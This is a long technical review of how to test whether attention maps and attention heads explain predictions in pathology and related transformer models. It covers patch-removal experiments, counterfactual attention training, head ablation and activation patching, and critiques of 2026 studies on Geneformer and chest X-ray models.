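On one positive slide that the CTransPath model missed, most of the attention was on fat. After Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed the fat, the model detected the tumour, so the fat was necessary for the error. If the classifier is linear, the fat must have counted against tumour, because removing neutral tissue would increase the other patches' weights in proportion, which changes the size of the total but not its sign.

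The same fat was rarely enough to cause an error on other slides. When the researchers added it to slides the models had classified correctly, it caused a miss on 1 of 42 slides with CTransPath, 5 of 30 with RetCCL, and one or two slides with each of the three other encoders they report. The attention map had suggested a good hypothesis, but it couldn't have shown how often the fat would cause errors on other slides.

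Another experiment tests the claim by Socolovsky and colleagues that an attention map would expose a model that relies on pen marks. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a blue square to every normal slide and trained a new model with UNI. It classified all test slides correctly. On positive slides, the attention map highlighted the tumour, but removing the tumour didn't change the predictions. The model could recognise a positive slide by the lack of a blue square, and an attention map can't highlight something that isn't there. A map of a normal slide might have revealed the squares, but someone who looked only at positive slides would have found the model convincing.

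Kaczmarzyk and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the blue square drove the model's decisions entirely. The model did not need tumour to call a slide positive, but tumour might still have been sufficient, because the positive slides had two clues and the researchers removed only the tumour. Adding tumour to a normal slide with a blue square would show whether the model had also learned to recognise tumour.

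### Predicted survival

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also trained survival models for breast cancer and melanoma, with c-indices of 0.667 and 0.557. They took the quarter of slides with the highest predicted risk and removed the 1% of patches with the most attention. This raised the predicted risk on 30 of 67 melanoma slides and 102 of 256 breast-cancer slides, although it should have lowered the risk if those patches had caused the high prediction. Unexpected effects were less common in the quarter with the lowest predicted risk, where high-attention patches raised the risk on 7 melanoma slides and 20 breast-cancer slides.

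For comparison, the researchers used a search that removes each patch in turn, records the change in the prediction, and puts the patch back. It then permanently removes the patch with the strongest effect in the chosen direction and repeats the process on the remaining patches. The patches it found always pushed the risk in the expected direction. This comparison is nearly circular, because the search picks patches by the same effect that the researchers then measure, so how often attention failed is the more informative result. The search is also slow. Removing 100 patches from a slide of 10,000 takes almost a million runs of the aggregator, unless the search removes several at a time.

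The survival models responded to tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes (TILs), immune cells inside the tumour that often indicate better survival. Adding patches with TILs from low-risk slides to high-risk slides lowered the average predicted risk from 0.37 to 0.20 in breast cancer and from 0.60 to 0.25 in melanoma. Removing such patches from low-risk slides raised it from 0.002 to 0.005 in breast cancer and from 0.064 to 0.126 in melanoma. The breast-cancer increase is 179%, but the predicted risk stayed very low, so TILs were not necessary for a low-risk prediction.

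The added patches came from low-risk patients and contained tumour cells as well as lymphocytes, so the milder tumour may also have lowered the predicted risk. A further melanoma experiment avoids this problem by copying the TIL patches already on a high-risk slide. Even with 100 times as many of these patches, the predicted risk fell by only 21%, compared with 59% for patches from low-risk slides. The patient's own TILs may have been few or unusual, but the difference suggests that something besides TILs contributed to the larger effect. Adding TIL-free patches from low-risk slides would test this.

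These results show what the models learned, and a c-index of 0.557 is only slightly better than chance. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues therefore present the melanoma experiment as a way to generate hypotheses about a treatment that multiplies a patient's own TILs, not as evidence that the treatment works.

### Similar patches, different effects

The last HIPPO task was to detect IDH gene mutations in brain tumours. The researchers took 38 tumours whose mutation the model had missed and removed 20% of the patches from each slide. Removing the patches with the most attention corrected 16% of the errors, while removing those found by the search corrected 76%. The same circularity applies here. It would also help to know how often the search can turn a correct negative into a false positive, since removing a fifth of a slide so selectively might change many predictions.

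Two maps can look almost identical but differ in the patches that determine the prediction. On one slide, the two methods chose 89% of the same patches, but removing the high-attention patches raised the predicted probability of a mutation only from 0.24 to 0.30, while removing the patches chosen by the other method raised it to 0.93.

The result was similar for a transformer aggregator. The search corrected 82% of the errors, last-layer attention 18% and attention rollout 27%.

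HIPPO can only remove or add whole patches, so it can't test a tumour cell separately from the stroma beside it. *SCALE* (2026) changes visual concepts instead, but selects them by comparing attention-weighted averages between classes.

### How few patches can support a prediction?

HIPPO tests a model after training. Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, instead trained a model to base its prediction on few patches. They started with a trained TransMIL-style aggregator and added a small network that gives each patch a selection score $z_i$ between 0 and 1. During training, the model processes each slide three times: once as it is, once with each patch vector multiplied by $z_i$ (the "keep" version), and once with each multiplied by $1 - z_i$ (the "drop" version). In outline, the loss is

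$$L = L_{\text{full}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{keep}} + \lambda_2 \max(p_{\text{drop}} - \beta,\, 0) + \lambda_3\, L_{\text{spread}} + \lambda_4\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i$$

The first two terms reward correct predictions from the full slide and the kept patches, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ also penalises confidence below a minimum. The third penalises the model if the dropped patches give the correct class a probability $p_{\text{drop}}$ above a limit $\beta$. The last two favour selecting a small number of patches, close together.

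After training, Jung and colleagues ranked the patches by selection score and counted how many the model needed to give the correct class a probability of at least 90%.

| Task | AUC before | AUC with ReaMIL | Patches needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer subtype | 0.969 | 0.983 | 8.2 |
| Breast cancer subtype | 0.897 | 0.904 | 16.0 |
| Clinically significant prostate cancer | 0.985 | 0.989 | 7.2 |

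The lung slides had about 6,000 patches on average, so 8.2 patches are about 0.14% of a slide, though the paper says fewer than 0.1%. All parts of the loss seem to matter. Removing the term for the kept patches, the dropped patches or the spread raised the average selection score from 0.002 to between 0.85 and 0.92, so the model kept nearly every patch.

This is good evidence that a model can be accurate with only a few patches, but not that an ordinary model relies on so few. Jung and colleagues give no count for the original aggregator because it has no selection scores, though they could have ranked its patches with a heatmap. The small gains in AUC may come partly from the extra training.

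The dropped patches from the lung slides do seem to contain information about the class. When the model saw only these patches, it gave the correct class a probability of 0.000, which Jung and colleagues take as a sign that the patches don't help to predict the class. But there are only two classes, so the model must have given the wrong one a probability of nearly 1, and uninformative patches should give a probability near 0.5. The model seems to have learned to give the wrong answer when the selected patches are missing, and it can do this for both subtypes only if the dropped patches still show which subtype is present.

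### Random attention as a comparison

Changing the attention weights while keeping the patches the same shows how the prediction depends on attention. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in trained language models. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) made such changes part of training in *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*. Their method, CIA-MIL, compares the output under the learned weights with the output under random weights, and trains the model to make the learned weights contribute more to the prediction.

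In the three-patch slide, the tumour, stroma and lymphocyte patches had scores of +5, +0.1 and −4. The learned weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 gave a total of 0.67, whereas equal weights of one third would give 0.37. Both totals use the same patches, so the difference of 0.30 measures the effect of the weights as a whole, not the importance of any one patch.

### Two attention maps from one model

*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random weights with learned ones. One attention module, the factual branch, makes the prediction, while a second, the counterfactual branch, learns weights that would weaken it. Both use the same patch vectors and classifier, so any difference in their outputs comes from the weights.

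If $u$ and $u^{\text{cf}}$ are the raw attention scores of the two branches and $F$ gives the resulting class scores, the difference in output is

$$\Delta F = F(u) - F(u^{\text{cf}})$$

The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \text{CE}\big(F(u),\, y\big) + \alpha\, \text{CE}\big(\Delta F,\, y\big) + \lambda\, D(u, u^{\text{cf}})$$

where $y$ is the correct class and CE is the cross-entropy after a softmax. The first part rewards a correct factual prediction. The second rewards a large difference between the branches in favour of the correct class, and the third keeps their raw scores close together. The distance $D$ is either the average absolute difference (L1) or one minus the cosine similarity.

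Suppose the correct class is the first of two, the factual scores are $(2, 0)$ and the counterfactual scores are $(-1, 1)$. Then $\Delta F = (3, -1)$, and the second part of the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-4}) \approx 0.02$. If the two branches gave the same scores, this part would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss can also be very small when both branches predict the first class, as with factual scores of $(10, 0)$ and counterfactual scores of $(5, 0)$.

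Chraki and colleagues also work out which weights the counterfactual branch should change. With a linear classifier, a small increase in patch $j$'s raw attention score changes a class score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_j} = a_j\,(s_j - F)$$

where $a_j$ is the patch's weight and $s_j$ its own score for the class. For the three-patch slide, this gives $+0.87$ for the tumour, $-0.40$ for the stroma and $-0.47$ for the lymphocytes. The most efficient way to weaken the cancer prediction is therefore to lower the tumour's raw score, even though the stroma has more attention. Apart from a factor of $-1/(1 - a_j)$, this is the same as the effect of deleting the patch.

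### Accuracy and perturbation curves

Chraki and colleagues compared ordinary attention pooling with both methods on five tasks. The figures are AUCs in percent, except for the last row, which gives balanced accuracy.

| Task | Attention pooling | CIA-MIL | CAR-MIL (L1) | CAR-MIL (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Lung cancer subtype | 97.6 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
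| TP53 mutation | 74.0 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Lymph-node tumour | 98.7 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Breast tissue type | 38.2 | 37.6 | 40.8 | 43.1 |

Neither method reduces accuracy much, and CAR-MIL may improve it on the harder tasks. The gain for TP53 is about as large as the variation between training runs, with standard deviations of around 4 points. Chraki and colleagues report that no other attention-based method was significantly better than CAR-MIL, but this does not show that CAR-MIL was better than the others.

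They also tested the maps on two of the digit tasks from Hense and colleagues, where the right evidence is known. As evidence against the class, they used low weights for ordinary attention and the counterfactual map for CAR-MIL. The score averages how well a method finds supporting and opposing digits. On the task with 8s and 9s, CAR-MIL scored 0.90 and ordinary attention 0.53. On consecutive digits, the scores were 0.85 and 0.62. Both methods scored 0.87 for supporting digits alone on the first task, so the whole gain there came from the separate map for opposing evidence. Single-patch scoring of the ordinary model reached 0.88 and 0.79 on the two tasks without any special training.

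On breast-cancer slides, Chraki and colleagues progressively removed patches, starting with those each model ranked highest. CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily, and CIA-MIL behaved similarly. With ordinary attention pooling, confidence sometimes rose as they removed more patches. They take the steady fall as evidence that the new attention weights are more faithful.

This comparison changes both the ranking and the model. The CAR-MIL ranking uses the difference between the two maps, which separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. Ordinary attention has no sign, so it cannot make this distinction. A model that relies on fewer patches will also lose confidence faster with any good ranking. Hense and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing several heatmaps for the same model. A curve for each model with patches removed in random order would show how much of the difference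 comes from the ranking.

It is also doubtful that the counterfactual map shows a minimal change. On the breast-tissue slides, the L1 version's two maps had a correlation of −0.67, so patches with high attention in one tended to have low attention in the other. The distance could still be small if the raw scores were all similar, because slight changes could then reverse their order. With the cosine distance, the correlation varied widely, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.63.

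CAR-MIL's two branches can show that weighting the same tissue differently would weaken a prediction. Researchers still have to remove a particular tissue, as in the HIPPO experiments, before they can claim that the model needs it. Both counterfactual attention methods change how the model is trained, so their maps describe the new model and can't explain the predictions of an attention-pooling model already in use.

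Neither changing the tissue nor changing the attention weights isolates a head in the patch encoder, because HIPPO and the two attention methods all start from patch vectors that already combine the output of every encoder head. Removing a patch of fat removes what all the heads computed for it, and changing its slide-level weight changes how much the whole vector counts. If the prediction changes, the fat may matter, but the experiment can't show whether an encoder head that attends to white space contributed.

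## How to test a head by switching it off

To find out whether a model uses a particular attention head, researchers have to change that head and leave the rest of the model alone. The usual method is ablation, which means running the trained model with the head's output set to zero and measuring how much the prediction changes. Most of what we know about the pitfalls of ablation comes from language models, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows that the test can go wrong even when researchers switch off the right head.

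### Where to cut

Removing a head means setting its output to zero before the output projection, because the projection mixes all the heads' outputs into each number in the layer's output.

Suppose a layer has two heads, and each outputs a single number. Head A outputs 3 and head B outputs 1. The projection multiplies A's number by $(1, 2)$ and B's by $(4, -1)$ and adds the results.

| | First number | Second number |
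|---|---|---|
| From head A | 3 | 6 |
| From head B | 4 | −1 |
| Layer's output | 7 | 5 |
| Output with head A removed | 4 | −1 |
| Output with the first number set to zero | 0 | 5 |

The last row shows a common error. The programmer cuts the layer's output into as many slices as there are heads and sets the first slice to zero, thinking it belongs to head A. This deletes all of B's 4 and leaves A's 6. The software gives no warning because the slices have the right length. Huang found this error in an existing program that nobody had checked.

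To see how much the fault matters, Huang ran the faulty and corrected versions on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. The model read four random words followed by the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. For each head, Huang measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell when that head was switched off. The effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five lists again had no heads in common.

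Vision transformers have the same output projection, so a pathology study could make the same mistake. Huang's code includes a simple check that the intervention zeroes one head's slice of the projection's input and leaves the rest of that input unchanged.

### Measuring the damage

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right. When accuracy is that high, it falls only if the damage is large enough to change an answer. Huang also used simple addition as a comparison task, but the model scored 0% on it, so its accuracy couldn't fall. The log-probability can fall on both tasks. Accuracy would also fail to reflect smaller damage in the UNI model that Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested, which classified every original slide correctly. A researcher who switched off its encoder's heads would need to record the class score before softmax as well as the diagnosis.

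Huang used half of the 200 copying examples to pick the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and the other half to test them. Ranking all 144 heads by damage gave almost the same order in both halves (Spearman's $\rho$ = 0.974). On the test half, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third.

Removing any head may do some damage, so Huang compared that number with the effects of removing random sets of five heads. The first 1,000 sets were drawn from the whole model, and another 1,000 had the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. The average effects were 0.029 and 0.051, respectively, and no set reached 0.412. The second comparison matters because four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where a change can disturb all the later layers.

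The result is solid but less impressive than it looks, because Huang chose the five heads for their large effects. With such a stable ranking, they were almost certain to have larger effects than random heads. The comparison would be more informative for heads chosen for another reason, such as their attention maps. Huang also averaged the effects of removing each head separately and didn't test removing all five together.

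The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is weaker. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the right answer in addition, by about 0.27 on average. The difference between the two tasks was 0.139, compared with 0.011 for random heads, with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run that Huang had committed to reporting regardless of the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the heads seemed specific to copying ($p = 0.001$). In GPT-2 small, the heads clearly affect copying, but removing them may disrupt the model in general. Addition is also an awkward comparison, because the model can't do it.

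### What to put in the head's place

Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. Suppose one number in that output is 11 for tumour patches and 9 for stroma patches. The difference of 2 distinguishes the tissues, but later layers were trained on values near 10. Zero is far outside that range, so it might change the prediction even if those layers don't use the difference between 9 and 11.

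| Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the head passes on | May put the model in a state it never met in training |
| The head's average output over many images | Whatever varies between images | The average may not resemble the output for any real image |
| The head's output for another image | Whatever differs between the two images | The result depends on the choice of image |

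Huang tested only zeros and acknowledges that the unfamiliar state could cause part of the measured effect. In the example above, using the average output of 10 would remove the information about the tissue but still give later layers a typical value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends the third option, which gives the most control over what changes.

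### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ only in the thing under study. For example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the sentences "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence and record its scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
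3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but replace one head's output with the saved one. Everything after that head then responds to the replacement.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards "Paris".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other heads.

If $D$ is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", the effect of a head is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Colosseum}}}{D_{\text{Eiffel}} - D_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

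Suppose $D$ is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −2 for the Colosseum and 1 after patching. The effect is $3/6 = 0.5$, so patching this head alone moves the model halfway to the other answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to the probability of "Paris", partly because probability can miss heads that make the right answer less likely.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting an output from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run and checking whether "Paris" is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. As with tumour and lymphocytes in the HPV example, it matters whether a later part of the model needs both of two heads or only one of them:

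| Experiment | Needs both heads | Needs either head |
|---|---|---|
| Put one right output into the run with the wrong answer | No effect | Restores the right answer |
| Put one wrong output into the run with the right answer | Loses the right answer | No effect |

The first experiment tests whether a head is sufficient, like the keep-one-head test in MHAttnSurv, and the second whether it is necessary.

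Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a swap between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find the parts of the model that handle the person's identity, but not those that recognise that the answer should be a country. Similarly, swapping between a tumour patch and a stroma patch would not reveal a head that only distinguishes tissue from empty glass.

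The inputs should also be realistic. Some studies produce the second input by adding random noise to the first. Zhang and Nanda found that different heads in GPT-2 small appeared important depending on whether they used noise or a realistic swap. With noise, one head seemed to hurt performance on a task that earlier work had found it helps with. They suspect noise disrupts the model's normal operation. Black squares seem to have had a similar effect in the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues.

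Matched sentences line up word by word, but the tenth square of one tissue patch has no counterpart in another patch. Swapping the head's output at the class token avoids this problem, because every patch has exactly one class token.

### Changing only where the head looks

Replacing a head's output tests whether the model uses that output. A head map shows only where the head attends. To test whether this attention pattern affects the model's output, researchers can change only the head's attention weights and keep its value vectors and output projection the same.

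The single-head example from the first section shows the difference. Its three tokens were the class token, a tumour square and a stroma square, with values of $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,4)$.

| Version of the head | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | (0.67, 0.98) |
| Flattened pattern | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.33, 1.33) |
| Removed output | None | (0, 0) |

A head with a flattened attention pattern still outputs an average of the whole patch, but it no longer gives tumour extra weight. If removing the head's output harms the prediction and flattening its pattern doesn't, the prediction depends on the head but not on that extra weight. The attention map would then be a poor guide to what the head contributes.

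Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this in 270 very small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, valid strings were properly nested, and invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore learn either to count the parentheses or to check the nesting. Li and colleagues then tested the models on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each but are wrongly nested.

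Some heads had attention patterns that clearly marked the places where a string had more closing than opening parentheses so far. Of the models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the pattern was a good predictor of a model's behavior.

Li and colleagues then flattened the attention of all heads. As expected, models with a head that consistently favoured the places that broke the nesting rule followed the rule less after flattening. But models with heads that switched between favouring and avoiding those places, depending on how the string ended, followed the rule *more* after flattening, so the pattern that seemed to represent the rule had been making the models follow it less. They got the same result when they used each head's average pattern instead of a flat one, and usually a weaker version when they changed one head at a time.

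On strings like those in training, flattening lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Anyone who tested only on such strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. These models are tiny and the task is artificial, but the result is a good reason to test pathology heads on slides from a hospital outside the training data.

Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In these models, too, a head's attention pattern helped predict which grammatical rule the model followed, but flattening the pattern changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average.

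### Why removing a head may have no effect

Two papers from 2019 made head removal a common method, and both found that translation models can lose many heads without translating much worse. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human translation.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set heads to zero in a trained translation model. They removed the encoder's 96 self-attention heads one at a time, and only eight removals changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount. Four of those eight improved it. The largest drop was 0.53 points, from a score of 36.05. They could also remove 20% of all the model's heads together without noticeable harm, and 40% of the heads in BERT, a model for understanding text. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. Some layers needed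 several heads. Keeping only one head in the last layer that connects the two languages lowered the score by at least 13.5 points.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of an encoder's 48 heads, and its score dropped by only 0.15 points. They multiplied each head's output by a gate that could close, and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. Heads with recognisable roles, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object, were removed last.

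Michel and colleagues measured which heads a finished model can do without. Voita and colleagues instead kept training the encoder as they removed heads, and saw some roles move to the heads that remained. Their result therefore shows how few heads the encoder needs after more training, not how few it used before.

Even without retraining, other heads can hide the effect of a removal, either because they already carry the same information or because a later head responds to the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that contribute little until another head fails. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that adds 1.0 to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 0.3. Heads in the same layer can't respond to each other's removal because they all read the same input.

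If removing a head has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the head has no role. When Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) removed six of the most influential heads from a classifier that detects malicious prompts, its F1 score fell by at most 0.015, and they too suspect compensation. HIPT's patch-level heads come in pairs that mark the same tissue, so removing only one of its two stroma heads would be a particularly weak test. Researchers should also remove similar heads together and compare the result with that of removing equally large groups of other heads.

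Kadem and Zheng point out that one head may do several things depending on the input, so even when removing it has a clear effect, that effect doesn't show which of those things mattered.

### A design for a tumour head and a stroma head

The following design is an illustration, not a published experiment. It uses a frozen patch encoder with 12 heads in its last layer. In the attention maps, head 4 seems to mark tumour and head 9 stroma. The encoder's class token serves as the vector for each patch, and a slide aggregator uses these vectors to predict microsatellite instability (MSI) in bowel cancer.

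Pathologists outline tumour and stroma on 100 slides from one hospital and 100 from another. The researchers use the first set to choose the heads and the second only for testing. For every head in the last layer, they calculate the chance that a random tumour square gets more attention from the class token than a random stroma square in the same patch. They label the head with the highest value the tumour head and the head with the lowest value the stroma head, even if these are not heads 4 and 9. If the preferences disappear on the second set, there is no specialised head to test.

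The researchers also use the first set to train two simple classifiers on the patch vectors, one to detect tumour and one to detect stroma. Switching off a head should affect one task more than the other. The two tasks should be about equally hard, with accuracy above chance but below perfect on both.

On the second set, they change one head at a time in two ways. First, they replace its output for the class token, before the output projection, with its average over patches from the first set. Half of those patches should be mostly tumour and half mostly stroma, because an average over tumour patches alone would leave the tumour information in place. Second, they restore the output and flatten the attention pattern:

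$$\tilde a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the class token's weights on the $N$ image squares. Its weights on itself and on any registers stay the same, so the change affects only the weights that a head map shows.

The other ten heads in the layer serve as controls and go through both procedures. Ten are too few to reach conventional statistical significance. Even if the tumour head has a larger effect than all of them, the p-value by Huang's formula is $1/11$, or about 0.09. The researchers can add heads from the layer before, or repeat the experiment with several encoders. They should also calculate the uncertainty across patients rather than patches, since patches from one tumour aren't independent.

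The table shows how to interpret the change in the tumour classifier's score on patches that contain tumour when the tumour head is switched off. "Falls" means the score falls clearly more than it does when the control heads are switched off.

| Average output | Flattened pattern | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The classifier uses the head's output, and it matters where the head attends |
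| Falls | Little change | The classifier uses the head's output, but not its preference for particular squares |
| Little change | Falls | The classifier can do without the head's information, but the wrong mixture of squares misleads it |
| Little change | Little change | The head is unnecessary on its own, perhaps because another head carries the same information |
| Rises | Rises | The head's usual output counts against tumour, although its map highlights it |

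If changing the control heads lowers the score just as much, the damage is general and isn't evidence of a tumour head. If changing the tumour head lowers the stroma classifier's score as much as the tumour classifier's, the head matters but isn't specific to tumour. The best evidence for the two labels would be that changing the tumour head mainly harms the tumour classifier and changing the stroma head mainly harms the stroma classifier.

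If neither change has much effect, the next step is to change the two or three heads that attend most selectively to tumour at the same time. If the score then falls more than it does with control groups of the same size, the heads were probably compensating for one another. If it still doesn't fall, the tumour information may reach the class token through earlier layers, which this experiment doesn't change.

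The researchers then apply the same changes to every patch of a slide and record the aggregator's score for the correct MSI status. If the tumour classifier depends on a head that the MSI prediction doesn't need, the head carries information about tumour, but its map doesn't help to explain the MSI prediction. A lower MSI score may come from the changed patch vectors themselves or from the shift they cause in the aggregator's attention. Repeating the run with the original slide-level attention weights would show how much of the drop comes from that shift.

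These tests require little computing because they change only the last layer. The researchers can run the earlier layers once, save the result and recompute only the final step for each head.

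## Heads switched off in single-cell, chest X-ray and tabular models

By December 2026, searches of arXiv had found no study that removes or patches single heads in a patch encoder and measures the effect on predictions, though a medical journal may have published one. Springenberg and colleagues scored encoder heads for overlap with nuclei, which measures only where the heads attend. Jiang and colleagues tested heads one at a time, but in a slide aggregator.

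The most closely related experiments are three 2026 studies of transformers that process gene activity, chest X-rays and tables. In each, researchers removed heads with striking attention patterns, and the patterns poorly predicted the effects of removal. Two of the studies also have problems that a similar pathology study should avoid.

### Gene regulation in Geneformer

Geneformer is a transformer trained on about 30 million cells. Its tokens are genes, ranked by how active they are in a cell, so each attention weight connects one gene to another. Some researchers have used these weights as a guide to which genes control which others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this approach on a version with 18 layers of 18 heads each.

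The test uses data from an experiment in which scientists turned down one gene at a time in leukaemia cells and recorded which other genes became more or less active. Kendiukhov used the model's attention to score the link between the turned-down gene and every other gene, then calculated the AUC, here the chance that a gene whose activity changed scored higher than one whose activity didn't. The AUC, averaged over 280 turned-down genes, was 0.704 for the attention in layer 13 and 0.703 for a simple correlation between the two genes' activity.

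To choose heads for removal, Kendiukhov compared the attention of all 324 heads with TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links. The five best heads matched it with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75, against an average of 0.58. They are like a tumour head in pathology because their attention matches something experts already recognise. Kendiukhov then set heads to zero or only flattened their attention patterns, and recalculated the score for the turned-down genes.

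| Change to the model | AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | |
| Top 5 heads removed | 0.704 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 removed | 0.704 | 0.94 |
| Top 20 removed | 0.703 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 removed | 0.701 | 0.10 |
| 20 random heads removed | 0.697 | below 0.00000001 |
| Bottom 5 removed | 0.706 | 0.005 |
| Top 5 flattened | 0.704 | |
| Top 10 flattened | 0.703 | |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones and that the useful information is spread across the whole network. Kendiukhov also checked whether the interventions had taken effect and found that all of them changed the model's internal vectors. Removing the top heads also changed the model's raw output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads.

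That last figure is hard to reconcile with the conclusion, since it suggests that the model's own output depends far more on the top heads than on random ones. The discrepancy may come from where Kendiukhov measured the score. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score for attention in layer 13. If the scores after each removal also came from layer 13, no change in a later layer could affect them. This would explain why removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704. It would also explain why removing the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15 had the same result, since even the one in layer 13 comes after that layer's attention.

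Heads that match TRRUST are concentrated in the late layers, so many of the top heads may come too late to affect the score. About two thirds of 20 random heads would come before layer 13, so the table may mostly compare late heads with early ones. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the top heads, as Huang did with GPT-2, would remove this problem.

Another result from the same study is more solid. Ranking the other genes by how much their activity varies between cells, regardless of which gene was turned down, predicted which genes would change with an AUC of 0.881, far above attention. A model that combined three such properties of single genes reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered the AUC by 0.0004. In retinal cells, attention did better than correlation (0.748 against 0.658), but variability did better than both (0.866).

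The match with TRRUST also mostly disappeared when Kendiukhov adjusted for how active the genes were. The AUC for attention fell from 0.66 to 0.54, where 0.50 is chance. A head's attention can therefore appear to reflect gene regulation because it is higher for certain genes, just as the attention of a "nuclei head" might only be higher for dark squares.

### Text in the corner of chest X-rays

Hospital software often stamps text in the corner of a chest X-ray, and a classifier may learn to rely on that text instead of the lungs, a problem similar to that of pen marks on pathology slides. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for heads that attend to such text in a 144-head vision transformer, using 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. The model had been trained on ordinary photographs, not X-rays.

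They first measured how concentrated each head's attention was, using the entropy of the class token's weights $a_i$ on the 196 image squares:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{196} a_i \ln a_i$$

Perfectly even attention gives 5.28, and lower values mean more concentrated attention. Three heads scored below 3. The lowest was head 10 in layer 8, at 2.88, equivalent to even attention over about 18 squares. On the first X-ray examined, this head put 0.346 of its attention on one square with text in the top left corner. The highest weight from any other head was 0.124.

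For each X-ray, they then divided the head's average attention in the corner by its average attention in the middle of the image, where the lungs are:

$$\text{corner-to-lung ratio} = \frac{\text{mean weight of the top-left } 3 \times 3 \text{ squares}}{\text{mean weight of the central } 6 \times 6 \text{ squares}}$$

They counted an image as affected if its ratio was above 2, and 123 of the 200 images were. The average ratio was 57.5 in these and 0.77 in the rest.

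The ratio of 57.5 is so high mainly because the lungs received almost no attention. In the affected images, the nine corner squares had an average weight of 0.0164, so together they received about 15% of the attention. That is three times their share of the area, but most of the attention went elsewhere. Muhumuza and Kalenzi later write that the head puts 34.6% of its attention on the text in 62% of images, but the 34.6% comes from a single X-ray.

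They found similar heads in two other vision transformers, with 88% and 80% of the images affected. For each model, they report the most extreme of at least 144 heads. With that many heads, one will usually favour a high-contrast corner, so this doesn't show that the models have learned to read text.

### Editing the image and removing the head

Muhumuza and Kalenzi describe their next test as activation patching, but they edited the images rather than the model's internal values. When they first covered the corner with a grey square, the head attended to the corner even more, because the square stood out. When they then filled the corner with realistic texture, attention to it fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the affected images and hardly changed in the others (0.99).

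This is good evidence that the head responds to something about the text, but it doesn't show that any diagnosis depends on the head. They therefore also removed it from two classifiers that had been trained further on chest X-rays. This changed the diagnosis for 5% of the images with the first classifier and 0.5% with the second. If the head helped the classifier use the text, removing it should have changed more diagnoses in the affected images, but it didn't.

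| Heads removed from the first classifier | Affected images: diagnosis changed | Other images: diagnosis changed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10 in layer 8 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| All three concentrated heads | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many parts of the network carry the information about the text, so the model can use it even without these heads. They say the three-head test rules out the alternative explanation that the text has little influence on the diagnosis.

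The study's results don't rule out that the classifiers ignore the text in the X-rays. Other heads can hide the effect of removing a head, but only if the text affects the diagnosis, and the study doesn't report whether it does. The researchers already had versions of the X-rays without the text, so they could have run the classifiers on both versions and compared the diagnoses.

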